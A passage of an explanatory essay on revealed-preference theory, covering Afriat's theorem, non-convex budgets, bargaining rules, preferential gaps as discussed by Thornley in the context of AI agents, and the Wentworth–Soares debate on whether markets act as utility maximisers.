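| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

Each basket is strictly better than the other by this test, which is impossible for anyone whose utility function increases with both fruits. She also wasted money, since buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $16 instead of $20.

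Afriat's theorem of 1967 states that GARP is the only restriction there is. If purchases at market prices satisfy it, some continuous utility function that increases with every good makes each purchase the best affordable one. Dziewulski and colleagues' proof builds the function from the data:

1. For each purchase *t*, find a number *u*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ such that, for every other purchase *s*, *u*ₛ is at most *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (the cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t*, minus the amount spent at *t*). GARP guarantees that such numbers exist, and linear programming finds them.
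2. Score any basket by working out *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (its cost at the prices of *t*, minus the amount spent at *t*) for every purchase, and take the smallest result.

Any basket she could afford at *t* costs no more than she spent, so it scores at most *u*ₜ. The inequalities in step 1 ensure that the basket she bought scores exactly *u*ₜ, so no affordable basket scores higher.

For example, suppose she buys 4 apples and 3 pears in week 1, and 3 apples and 4 pears in week 2. Each basket costs $10 when she buys it and would have cost $11 in the other week, so her choices don't contradict each other. We can set both *u*ₜ to 0 and both *λ*ₜ to 1, which makes a basket's score the smaller of its two weekly costs, minus 10. This is a sensible utility function with no fixed exchange rate between apples and pears. An extra unit of whichever fruit the basket has less of adds two points, and an extra unit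 of the other adds one.

The function from step 2 is always concave, which means that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of their values. We can therefore never tell from consistent purchases at market prices that someone dislikes mixtures, even if she does. For example, a shopper who ranks baskets by the larger of the two amounts will spend all her money on the cheaper fruit, and so will a shopper who ranks them by the total. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012), in *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets*, quote Paul Samuelson's 1958 remark that the points a competitive market can't show us are "shrouded in eternal darkness". Straight budget lines miss the non-convex parts of a person's preferences in the same way that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front.

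When goods are sold only in whole units, a shopper can violate GARP even if she chooses as well as she can. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, restated here with fruit, an apple costs $3 and a pear $2, and the shopper buys one apple. Later the prices are reversed and she buys one pear. Her choices violate GARP because each time she could have bought the other fruit for a dollar less. But if she has only $3 each time and ranks baskets by the total number of fruits, she could not have done better, because $3 buys only one fruit and she has no use for the spare dollar. Polisson and Quah proved in 2013 that the violation can't occur if she also wants some divisible good, since she would then buy the cheaper fruit and spend the remaining dollar on that good.

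### Curved and dented budgets

Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, extend the theorem to menus of almost any shape, including non-convex ones. The main requirement is that a person who can have a basket can also have any smaller one. They replace the cost of a basket with a function that is negative inside the menu, zero on its outer edge and positive beyond it, and otherwise use the same construction. Choices still satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function explains them, but sometimes no concave function does.

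Cherchye and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two curved budgets. Numbers make the argument easier to check. Let *a* be tons of apples and *p* tons of pears, and suppose the same person runs two farms in turn:

| Farm | Possible harvests | Choice | Value of the other choice in the farm's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a*² + 2*p*² at most 11 | (3, 1) | 19 |
| Second | 2*a*² + *p*² at most 11 | (1, 3) | 19 |

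Neither farm could have produced the harvest she chose on the other, so GARP holds. Suppose her utility is concave. Then the harvests she likes more than (3, 1) form a convex set outside the first farm's budget, and a straight line separates the two. Since the front is smooth, that line must be its tangent at (3, 1), which is 3*a* + 2*p* = 11. At (1, 3), 3*a* + 2*p* is only 9, so this harvest is below the line and she must like it less than (3, 1). The same argument at the second farm shows that she likes (3, 1) less than (1, 3), which is a contradiction.

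The utility function *a*^1.37 + *p*^1.37 does fit her choices. With this function, she prefers ten tons of one fruit to five tons of each, and she chose a mixture only because both farms have strongly diminishing returns. Her choices from budgets that bulge outwards reveal this preference, which choices at market prices would not have revealed.

Budgets dented along their whole length don't have this effect. If the harvests beyond the front form a convex set, as they do for the square-root front, consistent choices always fit some concave utility function. Forges and Minelli credit this result essentially to Matzkin (1991). So if someone picks the even split on the square-root front, we can rule out a fixed exchange rate, but no consistent series of choices from such fronts could show that she dislikes mixtures.

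Cherchye and colleagues test whether choices fit a concave utility function. They enlarge each budget until everything outside it forms a convex set, without including anything that has more of every good than the choice, and then check GARP on the enlarged budgets. For the two farms, the enlarged budgets are everything below the two tangents, and the choices fail GARP. There may be several ways to enlarge each budget, and the choices fit a concave utility function if they satisfy GARP for at least one combination of enlarged budgets. When the budgets have flat sides, the check reduces to linear programming.

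An observer who can design the menus can compare two baskets directly by offering only those two, plus anything smaller than either. The person's choice shows which one she ranks higher, although the deep notch between the baskets makes the menu non-convex, so the observer can't read off a price. Forges and Minelli prove that exactly one ranking fits if we know everything she would accept from every menu of their general type, her choices are consistent, and she never passes up a larger basket.

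### Efficient on every menu, with different weights

A choice rule can be efficient on every menu even if no fixed set of weights reproduces its choices. Wei Dai raised this objection in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, and it applies even when every menu is convex. The theorem provides weights for each menu separately, but replacing the rule with a weighted sum requires the same weights for every menu.

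Suppose someone ranks baskets of *a* apples and *p* pears by the product *ap*. On a menu where *a* + *p* = 10, she takes five apples and five pears, and the supporting price is one pear per apple. On a menu where 2*a* + *p* = 10, she takes 2.5 apples and five pears, and the supporting price is two pears per apple. If we use the first price to pick the most valuable basket on the second menu, we get ten pears and no apples, which she ranks last.

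Wei Dai was thinking of bargaining rules, which pick one outcome from those that two people could agree on. John Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule finds the most that each person could gain in any acceptable outcome, then picks the efficient outcome where their gains are in the same ratio as those maximums.

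Let Ann's and Bob's utilities be the two axes of the quarter disc with radius 10, and let both get nothing if they disagree. Then remove every outcome that gives Ann more than 8:

| Menu | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quarter disc | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| Without outcomes above 8 for Ann | (7.07, 7.07) | (6.25, 7.81) |

Nash's rule ignores the missing outcomes because it wasn't going to choose them. As long as the disagreement point is fixed, it maximises a single non-linear score on every menu, so it passes the consistency test although its supporting prices vary. (If Ann could get 2 without an agreement, the score itself would change, and the rule would pick about 7.6 for Ann and 6.5 for Bob from the whole quarter disc.)

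The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (7.07, 7.07) over (6.25, 7.81) on the first menu and does the opposite on the second, although both outcomes are available each time. Allowing ties doesn't explain the reversal, because the rule accepts only one outcome from each menu. Its choices are always Pareto optimal, but no ranking of outcomes explains them. Someone who finds the second division fairer because the most Ann could get is lower there will not regard the reversal as an error, but she has to accept that fairness then depends on outcomes that nobody chooses.

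Nisan agreed that efficiency on each menu is not equivalent to having weights, but replied that it becomes equivalent once we add a prior, which is a probability for each possible menu. Choosing a rule is then a single decision, and we can judge the rule by its expected results. Suppose the two straight menus above are equally likely. Someone who maximises the product gets (5, 5) or (2.5, 5), an average of 3.75 apples and 5 pears. Someone who values an apple at one and a half pears on both menus takes ten apples from the first and ten pears from the second, an average of 5 apples and 5 pears. The argument about Bob and his neighbour works the same way, with farms in place of menus.

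Wei Dai's answer was that the same difficulty returns one level up, because different priors lead to different weights. Suppose the person learns from Nisan's example and maximises the product of her expected amounts:

| Probability of the first menu | Expected apples | Expected pears | Pears per apple at the supporting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 2 |

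She wastes nothing under any of these priors, but no single rate explains her choices under all of them. Wei Dai thinks this matters, even though a real person has only one prior, because efficiency was supposed to persuade people to adopt a utility function and maximise it. If we need another procedure to find the right outcome before we can calculate the weights, maximising the weighted sum only repeats that work.

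The two traced part of their disagreement to the difference between behaving as if one maximised a function and actually calculating it. Nisan also added a note to the post conceding that it isn't clear whether to use one's present or earlier beliefs. His reply works for a chooser who can commit to a rule in advance and cares about averages, but the baker would reject it, as she rejected the coin flip.

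### Wasting nothing without a complete ranking

So far we have assumed that a consistent chooser can rank any two options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that an agent can avoid waste without being able to rank every pair. He is responding to a common claim in AI safety that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility will end up with less than it could have had. According to Thornley, no theorem proves this. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the results in each state of the world.

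Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be undecided after we add a dollar to the egg. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to assign the egg and the album equal utility, and adding the dollar would then raise the egg's utility above the album's.

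The usual argument against gaps is a money pump. Suppose a woman has a gap between C and ten apples, and another between C and nine apples. She swaps ten apples for C, then swaps C for nine apples, and ends up with one apple fewer. Neither swap went against her preferences, but refusing the second wouldn't have either, so she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley shows that if her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which offers are coming and can foresee her own choices, this policy never forces her to act against a preference.

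One can object that the ten apples are gone by the time she considers the nine, so it is odd to let them influence her. This is a fair objection to calling her choice rational, but a weaker one against Thornley, who is mainly predicting how capable artificial agents might behave. A designer or a training process could produce the policy whether or not it is rational.

Gaps make choices harder for an observer to interpret. Suppose the woman takes C rather than eleven apples one week, and ten apples rather than C the next. By the revealed-preference test, ten apples are at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as eleven apples, so she fails. If the fruit keeps, she ends up with 14 apples and 4 pears, one apple fewer than if she had made the opposite choices. Thornley's policy would prevent this loss if she knew about both menus in advance. If the fruit rots after a week, she has lost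 nothing that she cares about, and the failed test is evidence of a gap rather than waste.

### Markets and the choice of outcomes

Wentworth argued that markets are unwasteful systems of this kind. In his dialogue with Soares, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms, and Alice cares relatively more about peppers. An outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market price is three peppers per mushroom whether Alice or Bob owns nearly everything, but the market accepts the offer if Alice does and refuses it if Bob does. The response depends on who owns what, which can't be inferred from the price.

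The total stocks also differ between the two scenarios, so a utility function over totals could still explain both responses. To rule this out, suppose the market always holds ten peppers and ten mushrooms, and is offered five more peppers in exchange for four mushrooms. Alice ranks baskets by peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob by peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms, as in the dialogue. If Alice owns everything, accepting raises her score from 1,000 to 1,350. If Bob owns everything, accepting lowers his from 1,000 to 540. The market therefore accepts the offer in the first case and refuses it in the second, so no utility function over totals fits both choices.

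Soares replied that the natural outcomes are allocations, meaning how much each person has, rather than total peppers and mushrooms. A market can reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob, so we shouldn't expect it to have preferences over the totals. Redefining the outcomes this way is like counting tarts instead of fruit, and it carries the same risk of fitting any behaviour.

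Wentworth had a second example that survives the change. Consider two offers:

| Offer | Alice's peppers | Bob's mushrooms | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | +2 | Alice |
| Second | +3 | −2 | Bob |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | |

The market refuses each offer because it would leave one person worse off, and so misses out on two free peppers. Nobody can drain its resources through trades, but it doesn't take every sure gain. In Thornley's terms, it has a preferential gap between accepting and refusing.

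Soares answered that sufficiently capable traders would accept both offers, after which Alice would hand Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper better off. If side payments are impossible, they can still agree in advance. Suppose one of two offers will arrive with equal probability. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. Both gain on average by agreeing to accept whichever comes. Wentworth replied that a pancreas and a thalamus, which also share resources, will not make such arrangements, and Soares accepted that many existing systems are better at avoiding losses than at taking sure gains. They still disagreed about whether such systems are a good guide to intelligent agents.

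Soares also conceded that the traders' utility functions don't determine how to divide the gain, so the traders need a shared idea of fairness. If Alice and Bob use Nash's rule with a fixed disagreement point, an observer of their allocations will find that the pair maximises a single score. If they use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they can take every sure gain on offer, but the observer will still see them reverse a choice when an outcome they didn't pick is removed.
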